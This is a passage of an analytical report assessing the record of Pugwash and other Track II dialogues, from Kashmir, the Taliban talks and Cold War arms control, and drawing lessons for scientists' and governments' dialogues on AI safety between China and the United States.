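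The local press confirmed the outline. The Nepali Times reported nearly 50 delegates. A participant gave the group's consensus paper to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Dawn's *Pugwash process to seek 'feasible' solutions* reported that the participants wanted a peaceful settlement and had agreed to make the talks permanent, but had set no date for the next round.

Pugwash held another meeting in Islamabad from 10 to 12 March 2006. Pugwash's *Islamabad Workshop on Prospects for Self-Governance in Jammu and Kashmir* (2006) lists Omar Abdullah, an Indian member of parliament who led one of Kashmir's main parties, among the participants. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, received the delegates. Rediff's *Musharraf willing to attend round table on Kashmir* (2006) reported that he offered to join India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, at a round table in Srinagar or New Delhi. The foreign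 minister gave a dinner that ended in quarrels among the guests, according to Dawn. Yasin Malik, who led a movement for Kashmir's independence, came to Islamabad for the conference but stayed away from the dinner and the meeting with Musharraf.

Few Pugwash meetings have had such direct and well-confirmed access to a head of state. However, Rediff's *Pugwash conference on J&K begins* (2006) noted that Musharraf had already proposed the idea the delegates came to discuss, self-governance for Kashmir. The meeting gave him a chance to promote it to Indian politicians, and there is no sign that it changed his views.

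It does not seem to have changed minds in New Delhi either. The Indian government held its own seven-hour round table with Kashmiri leaders at the prime minister's residence. *Unfazed New Delhi Continues the Dialogue Process Despite Hurriyat’s Absence*, published by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, judged that the main thrust was to reject Musharraf's ideas and treat Kashmir as an internal matter.

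British Pugwash nevertheless credits the meetings with promoting progress on Kashmir, and its secretary, Tim Street, made the same claim in almost the same words in 2025. Neither names a decision that India or Pakistan took as a result. The two governments had also revived their official peace process before the Kathmandu meeting, so any improvement in those years had another likely cause.

### The talks with the Taliban

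Outsiders followed Pugwash's Afghan meetings more closely, so its reports can be compared with other accounts. On 2 and 3 May 2015, more than 40 people met in Al-Khor, Qatar. *Peace Talks Still the Main Game in Town*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, describes an eight-member Taliban delegation led by Mohammad Abbas Stanekzai, who had been a deputy minister under Taliban rule. About twenty people came from the other side, including an uncle of President Ashraf Ghani, at least two members of the government's High Peace Council and three women.

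Pugwash's old rule that participants represent only themselves was useful here because the Taliban did not want their fighters to think that peace talks had begun. The Taliban called the event a research conference, and Afghan officials described it as scientific discussions. But Pugwash was not a neutral host in every respect. According to The News' *Peace still a dream*, the organisers changed the guest list and agenda several times to meet Taliban demands.

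The Secretary General of Pugwash, the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, published a list of 15 common points. His report, *First Doha Meeting on Security in Afghanistan* (2015), described the mood as cooperative and friendly. Two Reuters journalists spoke by telephone to a Taliban participant, and their article, *Afghan negotiators unable to agree ceasefire* (Bakr and Ahmad, 2015), was less encouraging.

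| Subject | Pugwash's report | Outside accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | No mention | The Afghan side asked for one, and the Taliban refused while foreign forces remained (Bakr and Ahmad) |
| Foreign troops | Everybody agreed that they had to leave soon | The Taliban wanted them to leave before peace talks began (RUSI) |
| Constitution | Participants should discuss it in detail, and no party should monopolise power | The Taliban demanded a new draft based on Islamic principles (RUSI) |
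| Next step | More meetings, and a faster peace process | No agreement except to meet again (Bakr and Ahmad) |

Cotta-Ramusino set out to list what people had in common, and a refused ceasefire did not belong on that list. Everything on it may be true, but a reader who had only his report would not know that the two sides had disagreed about whether to stop fighting.

Press coverage was not always an independent check. Nordland (2015) reported in the *New York Times* article *Progress Reported on Women's issues in Informal Afghan-Taliban Talks* that the talks had produced a series of non-binding agreements, but he relied on the organisers' summary. RUSI's analyst likewise treated the point about power as an unprecedented public acceptance of power-sharing by the Taliban. That wording came from Cotta-Ramusino's report, which did not attribute it to anyone.

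About 55 people attended a second meeting in Doha on 23 and 24 January 2016. Dawn (2016) reported that the Afghan government sent no serving officials, though an adviser to the president was there. This time the participants' 18 points included a ceasefire as part of future negotiations (Cotta-Ramusino, *Second Doha Meeting on Peace and Security in Afghanistan*, 2016). The Taliban's spokesman used the occasion to repeat the movement's conditions for official talks. DW's *Taliban makes demands to join peace talks* (2016) lists them as the release of prisoners, removal from international blacklists and the reopening of the Taliban's office in Qatar. A month later, *Afghan Taliban 'unaware' of peace talk plans, says preconditions remain* reported that the conditions had not changed.

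Some Western officials still saw the meetings as useful, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that June that the Afghan government could explore a ceasefire there without the pressure of official talks (quoted in Pugwash, 2016). But in November the Taliban reportedly declined to attend the next round (Salam Watandar, *Taliban absent at Pugwash conference in Islamabad*, 2016). About 40 Afghan political leaders came to a meeting in Kabul three weeks later (Cotta Ramusino, *Kabul meeting on peace in Afghanistan*, 2017), and Pugwash put forward a 19-point peace proposal.

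In July 2019 more than 60 delegates, including Taliban representatives and government officials, met in Doha in their personal capacities. Crisis Group's *Afghanistan Diplomacy Gathers Steam Even as Attacks Increase* explains that this let the Taliban keep refusing direct talks with the government. Pugwash had used the same arrangement four years earlier, but many other unofficial talks use it too, which makes the resemblance weak evidence of Pugwash's influence.

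The Taliban took Kabul by force on 15 August 2021. They formed a government of their own and closed secondary schools to girls, although the 2015 report had recorded general agreement that no party should monopolise power and that education was valuable for both sexes. PIPS, a Pakistani research institute, cites the official peace process that began in 2018 as an example of how fragile such efforts are when the parties join half-heartedly or as a decoy. Hershberg suspects North Vietnam did much the same in 1967. Pugwash cannot fairly be blamed for an outcome that official negotiators could not prevent either, but its meetings were poor evidence of how the Taliban would use power.

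### Iran and a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction

British Pugwash also describes a continuing series of Track II talks on Middle Eastern security, including Iran's nuclear programme, but gives no dates, participants or results. It does not claim that these talks led to the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on that programme, and its account lacks the detail needed to test whether they did.

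Evidence of recent contact is firmer. The Pugwash (2025) programme for its Hiroshima conference listed three speakers on Middle Eastern security in closed sessions on the morning of 3 November 2025: Javad Zarif, who had negotiated the 2015 agreement as Iran's foreign minister; Itamar Yaar, a retired Israeli colonel and former deputy national security adviser; and Saeed Khatibzadeh, a serving Iranian deputy foreign minister. Bringing them together on one programme was an achievement, because Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites less than five months before. But each man had a separate half-hour session, and the programme does not show whether the Iranians and the Israeli spoke to each other. The Japan Times (2025) confirmed that the Middle East was on the agenda.

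At the end of the conference, Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) condemned recent attacks on nuclear facilities as violating the commitment not to strike sites under international safeguards. In 2026 Pugwash's leaders were appealing for restraint over military action involving Iran, according to The Trebuchet's blog post *Pugwash Conferences*. The private talks had not given Pugwash a visible way to influence decisions about the use of force, whatever else they had achieved.

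Pugwash has achieved even less towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which would require a treaty committing every state in the region to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No such treaty exists. The work Pugwash lists under this heading includes a conference that its Iraqi group organised in Sulaymaniya on 19 April 2025 to commemorate the use of chemical weapons. That may help maintain attention to the subject, but it does not come close to getting Israel, Iran and the Arab states to negotiate.

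### Hiroshima, Stockholm and the Russians

Pugwash now divides its work into nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security, which includes subjects such as AI. A Pugwash statement for the 80th anniversary of the atomic bombings lists Hussain Al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist and former Iraqi oil minister, as president and Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, as Secretary General. Götz Neuneck chairs the Council and Tatsujiro Suzuki the Executive Committee.

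The 63rd and most recent general conference took place in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025. The Japan Times reported about 190 participants from around 40 countries and regions, while Hiroshima Prefecture put the number at about 150. The conference relied on many donors for funding rather than on a national academy of sciences. Those the organisers thanked included the MacArthur Foundation, the Simons Foundation Canada, a Buddhist organisation, the city and several local companies.

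Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the kind of confrontation Pugwash was set up to discuss, but made it harder to bring the two sides together. At Hiroshima, Sergey Oznobishchev, of a Moscow research institute, was due to join Pavlo Klimkin, Ukraine's foreign minister from 2014 to 2019, in a closed session on European security. Pugwash has also held workshops on European security in Belgrade and Yerevan. Russians can enter Serbia and Armenia without a visa, which may have influenced the choice.

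Pugwash and a London University project held a workshop on the effects of nuclear war in Stockholm on 12 June 2026. No Russians took part. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) summarises the discussion. Fires in bombed cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. Some models projected an almost total failure of staple crops in the Nordic region for up to five years, and a collapse in fish stocks, making the lost food hard to replace. Ports that rarely freeze might ice over, so one proposal was to invest in icebreakers. Participants concluded that even a "limited" nuclear war would be catastrophic, and that governments should plan for a breakdown of food, trade and health care across the world. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November, collects papers that build on the workshop.

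No Russians attended the workshop to offer another view, according to a footnote in its report. Their absence matters little for the climate models, since the effect of soot does not depend on who runs the simulation. But the participants had to guess how Moscow would interpret Nordic decisions, so it matters much more for their discussion of NATO, Russian threats and the risk of misunderstanding along the Finnish border.

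Pugwash was still talking to Russians, however. According to Pugwash, Russian and Nordic experts took part in an online seminar on European security on 21 October 2026. A video call is a poor substitute for a conference because participants can't share meals or go for walks together.

### Access then and now

In the 1960s, participants such as Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger went on to work in the White House, and Aleksandr Topchiev could report to Khrushchev. The Hiroshima programme lists no serving American or Russian officials as speakers. Thomas Countryman, the most senior former American diplomat listed, left the State Department in January 2017. Sergey Batsanov, a member of the Pugwash Council, last served as a Russian ambassador in 1993.

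Former officials can still be useful because they know how their governments make decisions, and some can telephone a successor. But a retired politician may have little influence on the people now in power, or may be their opponent. At Hiroshima, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert was due to discuss peace with Nasser Al-Kidwa, a former Palestinian foreign minister. Olmert had left office in 2009, and Al-Kidwa's party, Fatah, had expelled him from its Central Committee. The two had already published a joint peace proposal in 2024, so Pugwash was offering them an audience for it.

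Pugwash probably has much less access to officials in Washington and Moscow than it had in the 1960s. It has sometimes had better access to governments in regional disputes. Its delegates had access to Musharraf in 2006, and it may still have access to Iran's foreign ministry. The comparison with the 1960s is uncertain because much of the evidence for Pugwash's earlier access emerged only when archives opened. It may be decades before anyone can check what officials thought of the delegation Hallberg led to New York and Washington in December 2024.

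The change on the Russian side is easier to see. The Russians listed as speakers at Hiroshima were a retired diplomat and two analysts from Moscow research institutes, not leaders of the Academy of Sciences, as Topchiev and Mikhail Millionshchikov had been.

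## Comparisons across cases and statistical studies

Pugwash scientists have met far more often than governments have signed treaties, and historians have written mostly about the meetings that seemed to produce results. Philanthropists have looked for a broader pattern because they wanted to know whether such meetings are worth funding, and political scientists have looked for one by comparing large numbers of official and unofficial attempts to settle conflicts.

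### Rubinson's review and its readers

*Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) surveys what historians have written about Pugwash. It came out of a grant to the Urban Institute for studying the history of philanthropy from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, summarised the review's main claims. Rubinson found that historians associate Pugwash above all with the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty, and he cited people closely involved in both negotiations who credited it. He thought Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, because Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons. He also reported the historian Lawrence Wittner's view that Gorbachev would probably not have been such a transformative leader without the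 antinuclear movement.

These claims rest mostly on testimony. Gorbachev was praising an organisation to its own head. Wittner was writing about a movement that included mass protests in many countries, so even if he is right, Pugwash deserves only a small part of the credit.

The works that Rubinson surveyed also overlap. He considered Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* the most groundbreaking book on Pugwash, and he used Rotblat's histories for details of Pugwash's finances. In the forum introduced by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian Lodovica Clavarino points out that Rotblat wrote many of the works on Pugwash. She suggests that historians should now evaluate Pugwash's effect on states' military policies. Rubinson acknowledged that its influence is hard to judge because its meetings were private, its organisation was complicated and it has no central archive.

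Karnofsky thought the review made a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced international politics, and he was struck by how little money it had needed. But he had not seen a detailed argument for its impact and wanted to learn more. He also doubted that donors could find a similar bargain today, since philanthropists now give far more and a series of meetings between top scientists would have little trouble raising $500,000 a year.

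Later summaries dropped some of this caution. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists Rubinson's work as a case study, although Karnofsky had stressed that it was not one. An encyclopedia entry by Pablo (2022), *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, cites the review as relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in enabling both treaties. The entry adds no new evidence, so the claim's appearance in all three places does not make it better supported. In *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call the organisation's impact on world politics "modest".

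The evidence for Pugwash's influence is fragmentary, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, finds that the same is often true of the evidence for foundations' influence on nuclear policy.

### What the statistics can show

Until 2010 most research on unofficial diplomacy consisted of case studies. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, made what he called the first study of a large number of cases. He compared the effectiveness of mediation by governments and international organisations with that of mediation by private people and groups. Official mediation tended to work better, which he attributed to its greater leverage and resources, but official and unofficial mediators working together could do better than either alone.

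Böhmelt studied outsiders who step into a conflict. Nobody mediated between the American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash, who were usually trying to change a weapons policy rather than settle a dispute. His results therefore apply best to the Vietnam contact of 1967 and to Pugwash's later work on Kashmir and Afghanistan.

A further problem is that mediators don't choose conflicts at random. Suppose that unofficial talks have no effect. In 50 disputes the governments are ready to settle, and 80 per cent of these disputes end in agreement. In another 50 the governments are not ready, and 20 per cent end in agreement. If mediators hold talks in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, 34 of the 50 disputes with talks end in agreement, compared with 16 of the 50 without, so the talks appear to more than double the success rate.

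The bias can also make mediators look worse than they are in a simple comparison, because they often take on harder conflicts. Pospieszna and Schneider, in *Dispute or Mediator?*, studied civil wars from 1945 to 2004 and found that intense and stalemated conflicts were more likely to attract mediation. They also found that mediation failed more often when a third party had proposed it than when the warring sides had, which fits the idea that the parties' own willingness matters most.

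Böhmelt tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each conflict was to attract mediation. It then estimates success among the mediated conflicts, allowing for unmeasured causes that affect both. The correction is most convincing when some factor makes mediation more likely but doesn't otherwise affect the result. Such a factor is hard to find in diplomacy, because almost anything that brings in a mediator, such as pressure from a powerful ally, can also help produce a settlement. The evidence for the advantage of combined mediation has a similar weakness, since governments may let private groups help mainly when they already want a deal.

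Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* tells philanthropists that Track II talks are highly promising and that there are theoretical and empirical reasons to think they can help resolve disputes. But Stephen Clare, who wrote the full report, gave little weight to the one statistical analysis he found, according to Rani Martin, whose 2022 case study of the ABM Treaty drew on his work. The analysis was not an experiment, no other study supported it, and it may not have measured what it was meant to measure.

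Supporters of dialogue also cite psychological research on contact between groups. A 2006 review of many such studies found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* does not rely on this research, because some of it concerns settings such as students sharing rooms, and nobody knows how a change in individual attitudes would alter a government's policy. Founders Pledge has helped to fund several dialogues, so its caution is to its credit.

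### The successes that Evangelista lists

Historians have fewer cases to work with, but they can choose them carefully. Evangelista was comparing missile defence, conventional forces and nuclear testing in 1994, according to the interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. The first chapters of *Unarmed Forces* follow all three issues under Khrushchev. Evangelista returned to the same issues under later leaders, so he could see what changed when the leader did. This is a better design than collecting treaties that scientists liked, but he found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped.

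In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista listed five "successes and partial successes" of the transnational movement, without saying which were only partial:

- restraints on nuclear testing
- limits on missile defences
- the withdrawal of short- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles
- a more defensive Soviet army and the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Europe
- the acceptance of intrusive on-site inspections

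He also promised in his outline to cover failures, but he named none. The last three successes all came under Gorbachev, so they are not independent evidence that scientists' networks work and could equally show that Gorbachev was unusual.

Evangelista also named other things that affected cooperation. One was that the two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces by the 1970s. The cost of weapons and the memory of the Second World War encouraged restraint, mainly in the Soviet Union, while public protest did so mainly in the United States. He also included scientists' easier access to leaders in Moscow, and disputes over human rights or foreign wars, which could delay an agreement on weapons. These possible causes outnumber the successes, so many different combinations would explain the successes equally well.

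### Multiple warheads

Among failed arms control efforts, the attempt to stop missiles from carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target, is the most useful to compare with the ABM Treaty. Many of the American scientists who opposed missile defence, including George Rathjens, also opposed these weapons. They made much the same argument in both cases and had the same colleagues in Moscow.

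The argument about crisis stability was arguably stronger here. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs to aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything can attack only 50 silos and has no missiles left. If each carries three, 67 missiles can attack all 100 silos and the attacker keeps 33 in reserve, so whoever strikes first gains a large advantage.

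The United States first flight-tested multiple-warhead missiles in August 1968 and began to deploy them in June 1970, so the SALT negotiators had little time to stop them. Opponents wanted to halt the tests because satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile once it was in service. In April 1970 the Americans proposed to ban both testing and deployment but demanded on-site inspection, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Neither side accepted the other's offer. SALT I let both countries put more warheads on their missiles, and the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

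At the 1967 Moscow meeting, Rathjens agreed that Soviet missile defences were one reason for the American programme. The ABM Treaty later largely removed that reason, but the programme continued.

Lack of access does not explain the failure to limit multiple warheads, because Henry Kissinger, who had sat with Rathjens at that meeting, was running American policy from the White House. In December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully in 1969 and 1970. The clearest difference between the two cases is the weapons themselves. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, while multiple warheads worked, were a fairly cheap way to add to a force, and were a technology in which the United States was ahead. This supports the view that governments give up weapons they don't much want.

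Evangelista's theory offers another explanation. Much of the resistance came from Washington, where the armed services and their allies in Congress had many chances to obstruct a ban, and Pugwash had been set up to reach Moscow as much as Washington. Both explanations are probably partly true. But neither supports the broader claim by Mikhail Millionshchikov and British Pugwash that Pugwash deserves credit for SALT I as well as the ABM Treaty. Martin, who is sympathetic to Pugwash, thinks it had little or no influence on the limits on offensive weapons.

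### The comprehensive test ban

After 1963 many scientists kept working for a ban on all nuclear tests. They did not get one in the 1960s, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests.

President Jimmy Carter reopened talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1977, with Frank Press, the seismologist from the 1963 Moscow talks, as his science adviser. By 1980 the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to sealed seismic stations on its territory and to a voluntary form of on-site inspection. The main technical idea from the 1962 Pugwash conference had thus been largely accepted, but there was still no treaty. The directors of the American weapons laboratories, who were also scientists with access to the president, had told Carter in 1978 that the country needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan,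 and the Reagan administration chose not to resume the talks, so testing continued, as the directors had wanted.

Von Hippel and colleagues compare Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing with Khrushchev's of 1958, which President Eisenhower joined five months later. Reagan never joined Gorbachev's because he wanted to go on testing, even though by 1986 American seismologists were monitoring the moratorium from Kazakhstan, which nobody had done for Eisenhower.

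Transnational scientist networks could help when both governments wanted an agreement. The 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was still unratified in the 1980s, partly because American officials doubted that seismic readings could show the size of Soviet explosions. Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes scientists' proposal for a joint experiment. Each country would set off a test, and teams from both would measure it using the seismic method and a hydrodynamic method, which tracks the shock wave close to the explosion. The governments did this in 1988, found that the seismic method worked, and ratified the treaty two years later. The article credits ratification to a few scientists. That goes a little far, since the governments had to agree to the experiment, but the scientists' proposal directly addressed the objection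 holding up the treaty. Verification was again an obstacle when negotiators returned to a complete ban in 1994, because it is harder to show that a country has tested nothing than that it has kept its tests below 150 kilotons.

### The Dartmouth Conferences

The Dartmouth Conferences are a partial test of whether it mattered that Pugwash participants were scientists. Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who visited Khrushchev in 1963, started the conferences, and most of the participants were not scientists. Like Pugwash, the group met repeatedly for decades, and some members had influence with their governments. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

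Dartmouth has no equally well-known claim to any of the treaties listed among Pugwash's achievements. Its clearest result came after the Cold War and did not concern nuclear weapons. In 1993, a Dartmouth task force on regional conflicts started a dialogue between factions in Tajikistan's civil war, and some of the dialogue's participants later took part in the official negotiations that led to the 1997 peace agreement.

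The difference in arms control results between the scientists and the Dartmouth group may come from what each tried to do, rather than from the scientists' ability to design a seismic station or explain what an interceptor would do. The Dartmouth organisers wanted to improve relations in general and seldom set out to solve a technical problem.

### Which conditions went with success

Martin concluded from the ABM case that effective talks require access to decision-makers, frequent contact that builds trust, and a moment when leaders are already interested in the policy. The joint experiments of the 1980s suggest a fourth condition, a specific technical proposal. The table applies all four to the main cases.

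| Case | Access to leaders | Repeated contact | Technical proposal | Leaders already wanted agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1962–63 | Yes | Some | Sealed seismic stations | Yes, after the Cuban crisis | Partial ban that did not need the stations |
| Vietnam, 1967 | Yes | For a few months | None | Doubtful in Hanoi | No talks |
| Missile defence, 1964–72 | Yes | Yes | A ban, but no new method | Yes, by about 1970 | Treaty; scientists' share disputed |
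| Multiple warheads, 1968–72 | Yes | Yes | A halt to flight tests | Not on this weapon | No limit |
| Biological weapons, 1964–72 | Mainly in Washington | Yes | Trial inspections | Yes | Treaty without inspections, which Moscow broke |
| Complete test ban, 1977–80 | Yes | Yes | Sealed seismic stations | At first | No treaty |
| Chemical weapons, 1974–93 | Through negotiators | Yes | Trial inspections | By the later 1980s | Treaty with inspections |
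| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Mainly in Moscow | Yes | Stations near test sites | Gorbachev only | Halt extended, then abandoned |
| Measuring tests, 1988–90 | Probably | Probably | Joint measurement | Yes | 1974 treaty ratified |
| Dartmouth, from 1960 | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Varied | No arms treaty clearly traced to it |
| Afghan talks, 2015–19 | Some | Some | None | Doubtful | Taliban took power by force |

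Access and repeated contact appear in almost every row of the table, including the failures, so they were clearly not enough for success. They may still have been necessary, but the table cannot show that, because historians rarely write about scientists who met only once and had no influential contacts.

The leaders' wish for an agreement matches the outcomes best, as every treaty in the table came when both sides wanted one. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians often judge what leaders wanted partly from what they signed. Leaders who want a treaty may also sign one without help from scientists. Evangelista's lecture lists nine nuclear arms control agreements from between 1959 and 1972. Four of these are missing from the achievements he reproduces from Millionshchikov's report: the Antarctic Treaty, the hot line between Washington and Moscow, the Outer Space Treaty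 and the Latin American nuclear-free zone. Scientists may have discussed these subjects too, but governments evidently reached some agreements that even Millionshchikov, Pugwash's Soviet advocate, did not credit to Pugwash.

The column on technical proposals is more revealing. The 1963 test ban and the 1972 biological weapons treaty did not use inspectors, so governments had no use for the scientists' equipment or trial visits. For chemical weapons and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, governments wanted verification but could not agree on how to do it. The scientists' practical work most clearly affected the terms or fate of a treaty in these two cases.

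This pattern is plausible, but it is drawn from very few cases. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and most of those combinations do not occur in the table. The cases are also not independent, since several involve the same people and lessons from one negotiation carried over to the next.

Five of the 11 cases ended in a treaty or its ratification, but we can't infer from this how often such talks succeed, because the cases are not a random sample. Some scholars choose only successes. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compares five successful cases of official and unofficial mediation. Such a study can show how the two kinds of mediation fit together, but not which features led to success, since failed talks may have had the same features.

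One failure, the case of multiple warheads, is enough to refute the idea that well-connected scientists with a good argument will get their way. But to estimate how often they do, researchers would need to know about the talks that left no trace. One reader of Martin's study suggested comparing Pugwash with a similar conference, or listing every major Track II dialogue. Such a list would be most useful if its compilers chose the entries before looking at the results.

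## What the record implies for scientists' dialogues on AI safety

The Cold War record suggests that scientists helped most when governments wanted a treaty but could not agree on how to verify compliance. Chinese and Western scientists made a broader claim in March 2024, when they met in Beijing to discuss how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. They wrote in their joint statement that coordination between scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War, and that humanity needed to coordinate again.

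### The scientists' meetings

The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao had convened the first with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. By July 2026 IDAIS listed four meetings.

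| Meeting | What the participants asked for | Contact with officials, by IDAIS's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance | Timed to come just before the British government's AI safety summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the statement |
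| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements and institutions, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on verification | Policymakers joined on the second day |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, "red lines" that others can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and systems designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials and company executives heard the proposals |

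IDAIS lists 47 signatories, eleven of whom signed all of the first three statements. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and executives and researchers from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only signatory listed as working for a leading American AI company.

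Companies took a much larger part in a series of meetings that Singapore's government began in April 2025. The second, in May 2026, led to a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft alongside those of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. As at Pugwash, they took part as individuals. Staff from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea and from a Chinese state research academy also took part.

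The contributors agreed on what researchers should study and stated that they were not writing a policy document. They want better ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. This year they added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. For example, an agent should have only the access its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it.

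A third set of talks deals with military uses. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds Track II dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Participants worked through two scenarios, one in which military AI misidentifies a civilian ship and one about AI-enabled weapons in a land war. They recommended starting with technical risks such as bias and unreliability, then arranging for countries to tell each other promptly about serious faults and incidents. They also wanted to slow AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people would have time to think.

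### The official talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI safety. The two sides discussed it on 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The next day Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and of agreeing on the main risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

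After the leaders met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text called it AI and said "in November".

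The governments left most details of the channel open. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state media account, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said time had been short and specifics would have to wait. It suggests the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government does not. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel.

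Bessent set out his hopes for the next round on 10 November. In a speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In a sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which is a much narrower commitment. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The readout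 mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

In 1962 Jerome Wiesner and Evgenii Fedorov seem to have left a private talk with different ideas of how many nuclear inspections Washington would accept. The parties to an unwritten promise about "major" military actions could likewise have different ideas of which actions count as major.

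The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also leave unclear whether officials held the separate AI session planned for November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. The caption above the essay still listed the dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

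### Whether the scientists influenced the governments

Some of what the governments agreed resembles the scientists' earlier proposals. The participants in Venice had asked for emergency agreements two years before the incident channel, and human control of AI has been a theme of every statement by the scientists since Beijing. This resemblance may not show influence, because officials and scientists who worry about the same technology often use the same words. Pugwash made too much of this kind of resemblance in its 1964 newsletter.

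The closest match is with the Tsinghua scenario about a misidentified ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report of 18 September about an incident that spring. An American military analyst studied a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East using a chatbot, which produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he did not know about it.

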